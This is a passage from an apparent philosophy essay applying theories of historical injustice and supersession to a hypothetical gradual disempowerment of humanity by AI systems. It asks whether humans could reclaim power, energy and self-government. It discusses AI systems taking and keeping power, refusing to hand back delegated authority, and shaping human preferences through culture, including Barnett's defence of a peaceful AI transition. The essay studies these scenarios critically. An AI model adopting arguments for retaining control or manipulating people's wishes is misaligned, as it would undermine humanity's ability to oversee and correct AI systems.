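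What humanity could demand also changes. Under the usual approach to responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, people look for whoever caused a harm and seek punishment or compensation. This model treats the harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. In a structural injustice, part of the normal state is itself unjust, and nobody can trace which contribution caused which part of the outcome. Young therefore proposes a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to the process shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. Similarly, the political theorist Catherine Lu assigns the duty to transform unjust global structures to those who help maintain them (Abdel-Nour 2018, *Responsibility for structural injustice*).

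*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having this duty. It suggests that people think otherwise because of more basic facts, possibly including benefiting from the injustice and being able to put it right. This matters in a disempowered world, where people who used AI services because they had no alternative would have taken part but could do little to change anything. If the duty depends on benefit or ability instead, it would fall mainly on the AI systems in charge and on whoever owned them, which seems more plausible.

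On the structural view, humanity would have a claim to reform. Reform might give people back their authority, so in practice it could look much like restitution. But the claim would be based on people being dominated now, so a population that had never governed itself would have it equally.

### When the rules are in dispute

Hume's account of property as a truce gives a different reason to deny that anyone did wrong. On that account, nothing is unjustly held until a truce exists. Suppose one group recognises AI systems as owners, another treats them only as property, and neither has prevailed. Their contest might wrong nobody until it was settled, because the two groups would have no shared rules to break.

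But this only works if no convention exists yet. In the conquest that Waldron imagines, the seizure is unjust by the old rules even if a new truce later ratifies it. Humanity already has such rules. Property law protects the towns' power stations, so a company that seized them could not claim that no rules of justice existed yet.

The argument is more persuasive where the rules are unsettled, as they are for minerals mined in space. If AI systems built industries on asteroids before anyone had agreed who could own asteroids, Hume's account implies that the systems would not have dispossessed humanity, however rich they became. If they acquired their wealth under existing property law, they would have broken no convention, so Hume and Nozick would agree on this point.

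### Barnett's peaceful transition

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful end to human dominance need not be a moral failure. By "peaceful" he means that there is no major violence and that AIs neither steal people's wealth nor subvert law and politics so completely that people lose all their rights. Humanity's share of wealth and power would still shrink, perhaps to a very low level. He compares this to the decline of Europe's landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance as a class over 100 to 200 years, but many of them prospered because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

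Barnett's main moral argument is that freedom should depend on what kind of mind someone has, not on what it is made of. People accept that a child may grow up, gain an adult's legal freedoms and use them to become powerful. He sees no good reason to deny the same chance to an AI with the mental capacities that justify those freedoms. He also thinks AIs with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to seize power violently. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, since people have far more experience of how children turn out than of how AIs do.

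It is uncertain whether AI systems will have minds of this kind. If they do, Barnett's argument shows that humanity has no right to a monopoly on power, and that AIs could rightfully own property and take part in politics. It does not show that humans could rightfully end up with no say. The aristocrats lost their privileges, but their descendants became citizens like everyone else, whereas people in a relative disempowerment might have votes that changed nothing.

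The hardest case is one in which AIs have equal votes and outnumber people a thousand to one. Nobody would have cheated, but humans would lose whenever the two groups disagreed. Many Indigenous peoples are in a comparable position, as small minorities with equal votes in states that settlers founded, and they still claim a right to govern themselves. Unlike humanity in Barnett's scenario, they can point to a wrong that made them a minority.

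### Which claims could lapse

The answers differ by route, and delegation needs to be separated from sale because it leaves the original right in place.

| Route | Is there an injustice to supersede? | What could later lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Force or fraud | Yes, wherever settled rules exist | The claim to restitution |
| Manipulated consent | Yes if it amounts to fraud, otherwise disputed | The claim to reverse the affected decisions |
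| Free sale or investment | Usually not | Nothing, because no restitution claim arose |
| Delegation | Only if the delegate refuses to give authority back | The claim to have it back |
| Change of law under competitive pressure | Yes if it strips unwilling people of their rights | The claim to have those rights back |

On the structural view, the last four routes may also involve injustice, because the combined outcome may be unjust even if no single step was. Waldron's examples begin with wrongful acts, but his thesis depends on the later situation becoming just, so it could arguably extend to structural injustice. The duty to reform could then lapse.

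Much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe consists of sales, delegation and legal changes. Humanity's claim to restitution might therefore be quite small, covering mainly authority that people had lent or that laws had taken from them. A claim to a fair share or a fair say would not depend on that history. If people still had no say after 500 years, their complaint could be as strong as on the first day, and they would not need to prove who had wronged their ancestors.

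Most real cases would mix fair deals with wrongful ones, and a wrong in one deal would not make all the others wrongful. If the company had bought 99 stations fairly and obtained one more by fraud, the defrauded town could ask for its own station back but not for the whole grid. That would change if the other 99 sales had depended on the fraud, for instance because those towns sold only after seeing forged accounts from the fraudulent sale.

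## Could the needs of those living under the new order override humanity's claim?

Suppose humanity has a valid claim to restitution because it lost control at least partly through fraud, unjust laws or delegates who would not step down. Of all the reasons this claim might end, the needs of others are the hardest to argue against. Few people would let a group die of thirst so that the owners of a waterhole could keep it to themselves. But in a rich world run by AI, no group would obviously be in that position.

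Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, uses an account of rights popularised by Joseph Raz to explain how need can change who has a right. On this account, someone has a right if their interest is important enough to place others under a duty and nothing weightier counts against it. The owners' interest in having a waterhole to themselves can justify a duty to stay away if outsiders have their own water, but not if staying away would kill them. The owners can therefore lose their exclusive right without having done anything wrong, and the outsiders gain a new one.

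The occupants' needs can override the original claim only if those needs count morally, returning the resource would leave too little to meet everyone's needs, and the occupants have no reasonable alternative. Harrison's story of the stranded explorers makes the last condition explicit, because the third bundle of resources is too far away for the needy group to reach alive. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions of property may become just in certain limited circumstances, and doubts that colonised Australia clearly meets the conditions. Australia's millions of residents undoubtedly have needs, which is less certain of those living under the new order.

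Writers on supersession also differ about how serious the need must be. Lambrecht describes occupants who depend on the land for survival. Waldron, in a 1992 article that Harrison quotes, also counts less serious needs. He objects that giving Maori exclusive rights now would leave some people hungry and others, who could have had a decent life, in poverty.

### Do AI systems have needs?

A need counts morally only if going without is bad for whoever has it. A data centre needs electricity in the way a car needs petrol, and leaving a car's tank empty does not wrong the car. On Raz's account, a right protects some part of its holder's well-being, so a system without well-being would have nothing for a right to protect.

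Nobody knows whether any AI system has well-being or ever will. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being requires consciousness or whether having goals of one's own is enough, and no accepted test can detect consciousness in a machine. Asking the systems doesn't settle the question. They learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their needs, so they could describe needs convincingly without having any.

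If AI systems have no needs, only human needs could override humanity's claim. Restoration would make the owners of AI companies less rich, but that is not the same as depriving them of something they need. The needs of people who rely on AI-run services are a more serious concern.

If AI systems have needs, they still wouldn't need everything they use. A system might need enough electricity to keep running and to preserve its memories, but merely want enough to run a million copies of itself. Once those copies exist, however, each might have needs of its own, and would be as innocent as the infants in Waldron's story. Kulveit and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computing power can replicate an AI system, whereas a human worker takes years to train. A population of AI systems might grow twentyfold in a day, while New Zealand's took well over a century.

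### Could they move, or wait?

Waldron's infants would die on the way to the next waterhole, but an AI system is a set of files that people can copy to another continent in hours. It would still need computers and power there, so it could move only if someone had built them. AI systems capable of running an economy could probably build solar farms in deserts that few people use, though. In that case they would be more like the Israeli settlers in the occupied territories, whom Waldron does not consider stranded.

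Unlike people, AI systems can also be paused. An operator can stop a program, save its exact state and restart it years later. If the system experiences nothing in between, it doesn't suffer from the wait, but after fifty years it could find its projects abandoned and everyone it had dealt with gone. And if nobody can be trusted to restart it, a pause may amount to killing it. People who had just regained control might not want to use electricity to revive their former rulers. Pausing is therefore a reasonable alternative only if the pause is fairly short and the promise to end it is credible.

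As a milder measure, AI systems could run at half speed or take turns running during a shortage, using perhaps half as much power. But a person who gets only half the food they need will starve. So even if AI needs matter as much as human needs, it would usually make sense for AI systems to cut back first.

### People who rely on AI-run supply

Suddenly returning energy or control to humans could kill people who had come to rely on AI-run hospitals and farms, whether or not the AI systems had needs of their own. This is probably the most realistic way that need could limit humanity's claim.

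In New Zealand, the people who would suffer most from losing the land are mostly not the people claiming it, whereas many of the people at risk in humanity's case would also be claimants. They could put off restoration for their own good without losing their claim, just as someone who delays collecting a debt is still owed the money. But humanity isn't one person, and those who wanted control back could not rightfully endanger others who relied on services such as hospitals. Still, people need these services to continue, but they don't need AI systems to own them. A town whose hospital depends on an AI-run power station, for example, could take back ownership of the station without cutting off the hospital, perhaps by keeping the AI as an operator for the time being.

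Authority is even easier to return. In a note drawing on the philosopher Cara Nine, Harrison distinguishes property in land from territorial sovereignty, the exclusive right to make, judge and enforce the law there. Giving the original owners exclusive use of the land might threaten the occupants' survival, but giving them sovereignty would not. If this is right, the occupants' needs mainly threaten humanity's claim to resources rather than its claim to authority, which is the larger part of what humanity would have lost. The argument depends on the restored government letting the occupants keep what they need. A human government that switched off the hospital, or permanently shut down AI systems that had well-being, would commit an injustice, but a constitution could forbid that.

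### An example with 100 units of energy

Suppose the world has a fixed supply of 100 units of energy a year. Humanity once held all of it, but AI systems have wrongfully taken 95 units, leaving humans with 5. Humans need 20 units and AI systems need 50, which leaves a surplus of 30. Assume for now that AI needs count as much as human needs and that the systems have no other source of energy.

If everyone's needs are met first and the surplus is allocated by historical claim, humans should have 20 units for their needs plus the whole surplus of 30, or 50 in total. They already hold 5, so the AI systems should return 45. If the surplus is instead divided in proportion to need, humans should get two-sevenths of it, or about 8.6 units, because they have 20 of the 70 units of need. Their total would then be about 28.6, so the AI systems should return about 23.6. If AI needs don't count at all,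 the systems should return all 95 units they hold.

The results change with the size of AI needs:

| Units AI systems need | Human share if history governs the surplus | Human share if the surplus follows need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 75 | 44.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |

The two rules agree if AI systems need nothing, because humans are then the only party with needs. They also agree if AI systems need 80 units, because no surplus remains. They differ most when AI systems need about 25 units. History is then worth about 31 units to humanity.

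Someone who thought it equally likely that AI systems need 50 units or nothing might count their needs as 25. The systems would then have to return 70 units under the first rule or about 39 under the second. This averaging is crude, since 25 is certain to be wrong. Pausing or slowing some systems while people tried to find out more might be safer.

These results depend heavily on the fixed supply. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a relative disempowerment would probably come with substantial economic growth. If AI systems had expanded the energy supply to 1,000 units, they could return all 100 that humanity once held and still have 900, or 18 times what they need, so their needs would give them no reason to keep any of humanity's original energy. In a rich world, need could therefore do little to override humanity's claim, except in an emergency or where the resource can't grow, as with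 land.

### Using something without owning it

Julio Montero, a political theorist at the University of Buenos Aires, argued in 2022 that people who take something they need may be entitled to use it without becoming its owners. Montero's main example is the Qom, an Indigenous people in northern Argentina. On this view, the Qom may have to share land with colonists' descendants who need it, but once everyone has the minimum that justice requires, which includes having their basic needs met, the Qom's earlier rights should still shape who gets what. Lambrecht says Montero limits supersession to cases where people fall below that minimum.

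In the energy example, AI systems could have a right to use 50 units while humanity still owned all 100. This would matter if the systems grew more efficient and needed only 30. The 20 units they saved would go back to humanity, whose share would rise to 70, whereas if the systems owned their 50 units, they could sell the savings or use them to run more copies. Montero also thinks that takers may owe compensation, and may have to move if they can later meet their needs elsewhere. The supersession would then be partial, because humanity would still own the energy, and dormant, because its right to full use could revive.

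One disadvantage is that the users would never be secure. A family that has farmed a field for a century can't easily plan if the owners may ask it to leave whenever another field becomes available. If AI systems had well-being, they might likewise live indefinitely at the mercy of owners who feared them.

In a 2022 reply to critics including Montero, Waldron refused to reduce the taker's share for either the taker's wrongdoing or someone else's prior ownership. An AI system first trained fifty years after the taking did no wrong, so it would be unfair to reduce its share as a punishment. But its share might still be reduced because humanity owned the energy first, just as an innocent buyer may have to return a stolen painting.

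Waldron gives no formula for dividing a surplus, and sharing in proportion to need is only one way to divide it without regard to history. If it is the right way, refusing the discount leaves humanity with 28.6 units instead of 50 in the main example, a loss of 21.4.

Montero has the stronger argument about need. Need explains why AI systems may use 50 units, but it can't explain why they should have any of the 30 that nobody needs. To give them a share of those 30, Waldron has to rely on his other idea, that people who find themselves side by side should divide resources as if they were a new community. Someone who rejects that idea can accept everything he says about thirst and still think the whole surplus belongs to humanity.

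### When the taker creates the shortage

Truccone-Borgogno applies supersession to climate change, where the taker's own use helps create its need. In the example, the world can safely emit only 300 units of greenhouse gases. Two groups, the North and the South, each consist of a past, a present and a future generation. Each of the six generations is entitled to 50 units and needs 25.

| Generation | The North uses | The South uses |
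|---|---|---|
| Past | 100 | 50 |
| Present | 50 | 50 |
| Left for both future generations | 50 in total | |

The North has used 150 units, which is the entire entitlement of its three generations. The South has used only 100, so on a strictly historical view the last 50 belong to its future generation. But the North's future generation needs 25 units to meet its basic needs, and that generation didn't cause the overuse. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that the South's future generation would lose its right to 25 of its 50 units, although it might have a claim to compensation. Nothing is left after both groups meet their needs, so the dispute between Montero and Waldron about the surplus doesn't arise.

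AI systems could be in a similar position. Earlier systems might have used humanity's energy to build the machines that later systems run on, so the later ones might now need 50 units a year. On Truccone-Borgogno's reasoning, that need would still count despite its origin. Whether takers should be able to profit from needs they created is a separate question.

One might object that a natural disaster causes the shortage in Waldron's story, whereas people cause all of it here. Truccone-Borgogno replies that the North's past generation didn't cause the shortage alone, because innocent generations also used units and could have used fewer. This reply is weak, since those who used only their fair share can hardly be responsible for the shortage in the same way. The innocence of the North's future generation is a better reason to let it have the 25 units, and that reason would hold even if the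 past generation had caused the whole shortage.

Truccone-Borgogno also considers whether clean energy would remove the North's need to emit. A 2017 study of 139 countries found that they could technically meet 80 per cent of their energy demand without fossil fuels by 2030, and all of it by 2050. Truccone-Borgogno answers that the change must also be politically feasible or likely, and doubts that it is. If it happened, the South's right could revive, so the supersession would be dormant.

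This answer is too generous to a party that could make the change itself. If AI systems could build their own solar farms but kept using humanity's energy because it was cheaper, their shortage would be their own choice. The North's future citizens have a better excuse, because their predecessors decided what to build and a single citizen can't replace a power grid. An AI system with no influence over energy policy might have the same excuse, but the systems that controlled that policy would not.

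### When humans are the ones in need

So far, this section has counted the needs of AI systems and their dependants against a return. But in an absolute disempowerment, humans would be the ones in need. They would be outbid for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive, because serving AI systems would be more profitable.

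Humans in the energy example are already in this position, since they need 20 units and hold only 5. They could demand another 15 without appealing to the past. If history determines how the surplus is divided, AI systems should return 45 units, 15 because people need them and 30 because humanity once owned them. If the surplus is instead divided by need, history plays no part, because the 8.6 units owed to humans beyond the first 15 are a fair share of what is left.

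The claim from need doesn't depend on whether a gradual disempowerment wronged anyone. People who had freely sold every power station would still be entitled to enough energy to live on. The claim also covers wealth that humanity never held, such as electricity from power stations that AI systems built. If AI systems had fairly produced the whole 1,000-unit supply, people with only 5 units could still demand 15 more.

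The difference between human and AI needs matters more in a severe shortage. Suppose the supply falls to 60 units when humans and AI systems together need 70. Dividing it in proportion to need would give humans about 17 of the 20 units they need, so some people might die. But if AI systems can safely slow down, humans should get all 20 and the systems should manage on 40.

The arguments people would use against AI systems also limit the claim. If Montero is right that need gives only a right of use, humans would not come to own the 15 units they drew from AI-built power stations. They might have to pay for them later, or give them up once they had another supply. People could not consistently apply this limit to AI systems in need but not to humans in need.

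Meeting people's needs would not give them back control. AI systems trying to keep power could end the claim from need by supplying 15 more units a year, a third of the 45 they should return if history determines who gets the surplus. People would then have enough to live on, and any further demand would have to rest on past ownership or on a right to a fair share and a say in decisions.

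## Would the claim weaken as people adapted and lost the ability to govern?

Changes in the claimants themselves, as well as other people's needs, could undercut humanity's claim. After a century under AI rule, people might no longer want control or know how to use it. Waldron's writings suggest that either change could help to supersede an injustice.

### Rebuilding a life around something else

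Waldron's 1992 argument starts from a view about why people have property rights. People make plans around what they control, so a thing can become, in a phrase Christie quotes from him, "in effect a part of" its owner's life. Taking it wrecks those plans, and returning it soon would rescue them. Returning it decades later usually wouldn't, because the owner has since had to make other plans and has put work and hope into them.

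Suppose a thief takes a concert violinist's only violin, and she retrains as a nurse. Getting it back after a month would save her career, but after thirty years it would only be a keepsake. On Waldron's account, her claim to the violin is much weaker by then, although the thief may still owe her something for the lost career.

In 2004 Waldron added support from Hume, who thought that habit makes people fond of whatever they have long had, while we "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". He also cites the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who argues that some possessions feel almost like part of their owners. Insurance money can satisfy a jeweller who loses a wedding ring to a burglar, but not a widow who loses her own. Waldron thinks such feelings are part of the relation between a person and a thing, and that justice has to take account of them.

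Even the feelings of people who had no right to the thing can matter. Waldron argues that if, as Locke thought, the effort a first settler puts into land matters morally, a later occupier's effort must come to matter too, even if that occupier drove someone out. He grants that the first settler's attachment, unlike the occupier's, doesn't grow at anybody's expense. Over time, the occupier's attachment grows while the victim's declines, and together these changes may trigger supersession.

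In humanity's case, people's attachment might decline without a rival one growing, if AI systems feel nothing. Even a weak claim can succeed if nothing opposes it. For example, the nurse's violin should still go back to her if it is lying forgotten in the thief's attic. People who had prospered under AI rule would have attachments too, but mostly to homes, work and neighbours. A family attached to its house can go on living there whoever makes the laws.

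Waldron's account also explains too little of ordinary ownership. Someone who inherits a cottage and never visits it has made no plans that depend on it, but a stranger who moves in still wrongs her. If property rights can exist without such plans, losing the plans can't always end the rights.

### Growing up without expecting power

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "hardship depends upon disappointment; disappointment upon expectation", and that expectation depends on what people know the law will do. He was defending a proposal that the state inherit the estates of people who died without close relatives. A distant cousin who had always known the law would give him nothing could hardly be disappointed.

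Waldron draws on Bentham to argue that courts may have to go on protecting an unjust holding once they have protected it for long enough, which is one reason for governments to get holdings right from the start. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks Waldron gives this point too little weight. Loewe argues that once the state has backed citizens' legitimate expectations, they are moral demands that nobody correcting an old injustice may disregard.

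Bentham's reasoning gives the weakest claim to people born after a gradual disempowerment. A woman born eighty years after the last election that decided anything might have learned from her teachers that AI systems govern. Her great-grandparents lost their say in government, but she never had one. If no law ever led her to expect a say, and she has planned a good life without one, she suffers no hardship in Bentham's sense.

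But when New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, before any other self-governing country, the law had given few of them any reason to expect it. Hardly anyone would now say that their low expectations weakened their claim. Parliament made laws that bound them, which gave them a claim to a say whether or not they had ever been used to voting. The woman born under AI rule could argue the same way.

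Loewe's point supports protecting some of what people would have come to rely on, such as pensions and contracts under the laws of an AI-run state. It gives much less support to the rulers' own expectation of staying in power, since they would have written the laws that encouraged that expectation.

### Memory and campaigning

Some people would refuse to forget what they had lost. Waldron considers someone who yearns for a lost thing and even organises their life around getting it back. He thinks this yearning gradually becomes different from the attachment Hume described, which is to things one sees and uses every day. His example is the Palestinian refugees, whose leaders, he writes, have worked to maintain the refugees' attachment to the land, partly by making it difficult for many of them to build new lives outside the camps. He accepts that an attachment can count even if someone fostered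 it deliberately, but he thinks that even a strenuous demand to return is not enough. One must also ask what place the expectation of living there again has in the refugees' present lives, a question he leaves open.

Waldron's test rewards people for not recovering. Suppose two families lose their farms to the same invader. One opens a shop and does well, while the other waits in a camp for fifty years. Under the test, the family in the camp keeps the stronger claim. It may well need the land more, which is a reason to help it first, but it seems perverse to weaken the other family's claim because it did well. People living under AI rule would likewise have a reason to turn down good schools and medicine, in case accepting them counted as adapting and weakened their claim.

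Waldron's distinction between having a thing and campaigning for it is clear for land, because campaigning for land doesn't let people farm it, but it is much less clear for self-government. People who meet, argue, choose spokespeople and agree on common aims are already governing themselves in a small way, so a long campaign for restoration would preserve some self-government.

Waldron mentions in a footnote a claim of this kind that outlasted most of the people who had suffered the original loss. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania broke away from the Soviet Union in 1991, they said they were restoring a sovereignty that the Soviets had illegally interrupted in 1940 and 1941. Other states were divided on whether to accept this description. Most people living in the three countries had been born since the annexation, but few would say this had weakened their claim. The case is less reassuring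 about losing the ability to govern, because people still staffed the courts, ministries and power stations of the Soviet republics.

### Contentment that the rulers produced

People may also stop wanting power because those who hold it have shaped what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that shrink to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If AI systems made most of a society's culture, they could encourage such preferences on a large scale, even unintentionally.

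Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment because people may not notice what they are losing. AI systems could decide which ideas reach whom, and could replace other humans as the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, and citizens can notice when their votes stop mattering, but a change in someone's values just feels like wanting something else. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and similar safeguards are insufficient because they rely on people recognising their loss.

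The paper argues this but doesn't measure it. Its main example is Sydney, an emotional and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney were likely to end up in the training data of later models, and researchers could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. That is some evidence that behaviour can spread among AI systems, but it isn't evidence that any human came to want something different. Sahoo also proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would track who makes and selects culture, how much people interact with one another and how diverse AI output is, so it wouldn't directly show whether anyone's wishes had been distorted.

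The argument is also risky if people take it too far. If contentment under AI rule is always a symptom of capture, nothing contented people say can count as evidence that they are content, and a small group of rebels could overrule everyone else in humanity's name. It would be fairer to ask whether people keep a preference once they know how it arose and have tried the alternative. Someone who prefers AI judges after a year of serving on human juries has given much better evidence of what she wants than someone whose AI companion has told her since childhood that juries are cruel.

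Suppose the rulers did dull people's interest in governing. Waldron could reply that the interest is still gone, whoever is to blame, and that it would be dishonest to pretend otherwise. He does let the effects of a wrong count against its victims, as with the infants stranded at the waterhole. But the infants would die if the owners got their water back, while nobody would die because people regained a power they had stopped caring about. People's indifference may remove one reason to return control, but it isn't a reason to withhold it.

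The rulers would also have been doing wrong while the indifference grew. As Butt argues in *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice* (2006), someone who fails in a duty to return something commits a further injustice. It would be odd if that injustice could cancel the duty.

If people understood what they had lost, could have it back and still preferred AI rule, they could waive their claim to restoration, but only for themselves.

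### When government outgrows its former holders

Wanting power back is not enough if nobody can use it. In *The Half-Life of Treaties*, Waldron (2006) discusses *rebus sic stantibus*, a doctrine of international law under which a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. As a thought experiment, he applies it to the Treaty of Waitangi's promise to preserve the authority of Maori chiefs. He suspects that the promise has lost most of its meaning, though he does not urge New Zealand to repudiate the treaty.

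One of Waldron's reasons is that the state has taken on wide responsibility for the economy, the environment and welfare, which he thinks requires fairly uniform authority over the whole country. Maori life has also changed. Many Maori live in cities and have not looked to their tribes for welfare or protection for two or three generations. A tribe may therefore keep its name and ceremonies after it has lost the functions of a government. In 2013 Waldron added that people now expect a state to do many things that earlier governments never attempted, and he resists returning sovereignty to a group that couldn't do them.

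Suppose that AI institutions replaced a human parliament a hundred years ago. They now balance a continent's power grid from second to second, detect epidemics within hours and settle a million legal disputes a day. Citizens take these services for granted, and no human assembly could provide them. If parliament still met, its role would be ceremonial. By Waldron's reasoning, humanity's claim to sovereignty might have lapsed, even if people badly wanted it back.

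*Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* (2007), a post on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk, contains the abstract of a reply that accuses Waldron of misreading what international law implies about such treaties. His favourite precedent could also be used against AI rulers. From 1535, the Ottoman Empire granted foreigners special privileges called capitulations, including immunity from most local courts. Turkey renounced them in 1914 as obsolete, and the Western powers agreed in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne to phase them out. Waldron takes this to show that an old arrangement can lapse when ideas about government change. But in this case the change gave a state back full authority over its own territory. Turkey also argued that it had reformed its legal system until it equalled Europe's. If people regained the ability to govern, they could make the same argument, and the obsolete arrangement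 might be whatever privileges their ancestors had granted to AI systems.

The doctrine also has an exception under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a state from relying on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty. By analogy, AI systems that had broken a promise to hand back power couldn't rely on the decay of human skills that followed. Waldron warns against reading the exception too broadly. East Germany cited changed circumstances when it left the Warsaw Pact in 1990, and he thinks it was entitled to, although its own change of attitude had helped cause those circumstances. But changing one's mind about an alliance is different from refusing to return power and then citing people's lost ability to govern as a reason to keep it.

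### Whose list of functions?

The philosopher Esme Murdock, who regards colonial injustice as ongoing, objects that Waldron treats the existing functions of the settler state as the right ones. Many American institutions do not work for Indigenous or Black people, and some grew out of bodies that existed to oppress them, as police forces grew out of slave patrols. Waldron replied that this might show that the present state isn't functioning adequately. If so, it would count against the claim that Indigenous sovereignty has been superseded, but it wouldn't refute his broader thesis of supersession.

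Christie similarly objects to the idea that Indigenous legal systems have lapsed because they are no longer active or viable. The objection is that settlers decide what "viable" means. According to Christie, many Indigenous societies see life as a web of binding responsibilities to one another and to the natural world. A people could keep up those responsibilities and still score badly on a list of administrative tasks.

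AI rulers could likewise set a test that only they would pass. Some of their work would exist only because there were so many AI systems, such as catching fraud that AI systems commit or refereeing trades that take a millionth of a second. Speed may also be the wrong measure. A court that decides a case in one second isn't clearly better than a slow one if people also want a judge who listens to them.

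Another difficulty for Waldron's argument is that he denies better administration would have justified colonisation. If a gap in competence couldn't justify taking power, it is unclear why it should block giving power back. The most promising answer is that millions of people now depend on a modern welfare state, as nobody did in 1840, and cutting off a service that someone depends on is worse than never having offered it. This is a good reply, but it is an argument from need, and need doesn't settle who should run the services.

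Governments have always relied on people with skills that ministers lack. Most health ministers can't perform surgery, but they choose priorities, appoint people who know how to do the work, check the results and dismiss those who fail. People would need the same abilities to govern through AI systems, and checking is the most fragile of them. If no human could tell whether an AI's flood plan was sound, a minister's approval of it would be a formality. Losing independent judgement would therefore threaten humanity's claim more than losing practical skills.

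Colonial powers often said that their subjects were not ready to govern themselves. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. The Congo became independent that year with fewer than thirty university graduates. Belgium had trained hardly any Congolese for senior posts, so it could not fairly use their inexperience as a reason to stay. But independence without preparation was also dangerous. The army mutinied within a week, and the province of Katanga seceded within a fortnight.

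### Could people learn again?

If people could relearn what they had lost, the supersession of their claim would be only temporary, and its length would depend on when they started relearning. Suppose a country needs 400 grid engineers and has exactly that many, spread evenly over forty-year careers. AI systems then take over and training stops. Ten engineers retire each year, so 100 remain after thirty years and none after forty. Assume that each engineer who stays for a full five years can train two apprentices.

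| Years after the takeover | Older engineers | Newly trained engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, when training restarts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 40 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 45 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The country would have enough engineers again within fifteen years. If it waited another ten years to restart training, no engineers would be left to teach, and people would have to learn from old manuals or from the AI systems they hoped to supervise. The systems might be excellent teachers, but students would have no independent way to check whether the lessons left anything out.

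Some tasks are beyond people however much they practice, such as balancing a power grid in milliseconds without a machine. But people who couldn't run an economy that relied on such tasks could still govern. They could choose institutions they understood, such as smaller grids and slower markets, and accept being poorer as a result. Whether that was worth it would be up to them, as long as they didn't cut off others who depended on the faster systems.

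A dormant claim would also put some duties on those in charge. They might be entitled to keep running the grid while people learned to run it. But closing the engineering schools would be a new wrong, because it would prolong the incapacity that justified their position.

### Does authority fade faster than property?

Cara Nine argued in 2008 that territorial rights, such as a political community's right to make and enforce law in a place, resist supersession. Nine distinguishes these rights from ownership of the land. Patton thinks Waldron's argument affects the rights of colonised peoples less than is commonly thought.

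A claim to a violin or farm may weaken as its owner builds a different life and becomes less attached to it. But people who have adapted to a government still live under its decisions, and each new generation does so from birth. Their claim to a say in those decisions doesn't depend on being attached to an institution they remember. If claims faded only because people lost their attachment, humanity's claim to govern itself would fade more slowly than its claim to property, and might not fade at all.

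A loss of skill would weaken humanity's claim to authority more than its claim to property. Someone can own a power station without understanding it, so losing skill hardly affects a claim to property. To govern, however, people have to be able to make decisions and see that others carry them out. Incompetence therefore threatens territorial rights more than need does. People who need water can get it under anyone's laws, provided the government can keep the supply running. Within a generation or two, loss of skill could suspend part of humanity's claim to authority while its claim to houses and farmland was still strong.

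People's claims to some property would depend on their claim to govern. Waldron argued in 2004 that Maori tribes had held the foreshore and seabed as part of their responsibility for governing a region, not as an economic asset. If they no longer govern the region, he sees little sense in treating these areas as their property. A human government might hold power grids, archives and armies in the same way. People's claim to them would then be dormant while their claim to govern was dormant, and would revive with it.

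A new institution, rather than the old government, might recover the powers humanity lost. In 2000 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that only traditional tribes could benefit from redress for lost fishing rights, although many Maori in the cities had turned to newer bodies, the Urban Maori Authorities. Waldron agreed with the dissenting judge that this ruling was too formal. If he is right, a claim can survive even if the institution that once held it has become purely ceremonial. People who had lived under AI rule for a century might have good reason not to trust their old parliament, and they could set up new assemblies to govern in its place.

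## Does the claim survive when the people first dispossessed have died?

If a woman born under AI rule asked for control to be given back, those in charge could reply that the people they wronged are dead and that she isn't one of them. Anyone making a claim based on an old injustice has to answer some version of this reply.

### People who owe their existence to the wrong

The philosopher Derek Parfit popularized the non-identity problem. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large events change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few generations, a gradual disempowerment would probably have affected the timing of every conception on Earth. A woman born under AI rule would therefore not exist without the disempowerment, and if her life is worth living, it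 is hard to see how the disempowerment made her worse off. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, describes how some people use the same argument to deny that slavery harmed the descendants of slaves, and finds that conclusion unintuitive.

The argument compares the woman's life with the life she would otherwise have had. Meyer proposes a second notion of harm that needs no such comparison, on which an act harms someone if it causes their life to fall below a certain standard, even if they wouldn't have existed without the act. This would support the claims of people in an absolute disempowerment, but it wouldn't obviously support the claims of those in a relative one. Lambrecht raises the same difficulty about Jews whose ancestors fled pogroms for North America and who, in many cases, now have good lives. The standard could include a say in government,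 but the claim would then depend mainly on what everyone is entitled to now rather than on what happened in the past.

Lambrecht's own solution is that a person can have a claim because someone wronged her, whether or not it made her worse off. A man who sneaks into a stranger's house and sleeps in the bed wrongs the owner, even if he leaves no trace. Lambrecht discusses an argument by the philosopher Rahul Kumar that slavery treated Black Americans as an inferior type of person, and so also wronged those not yet born. Similarly, a law that handed power to AI systems because humans were supposedly unfit to govern would demean every later human, even those who lived comfortably.

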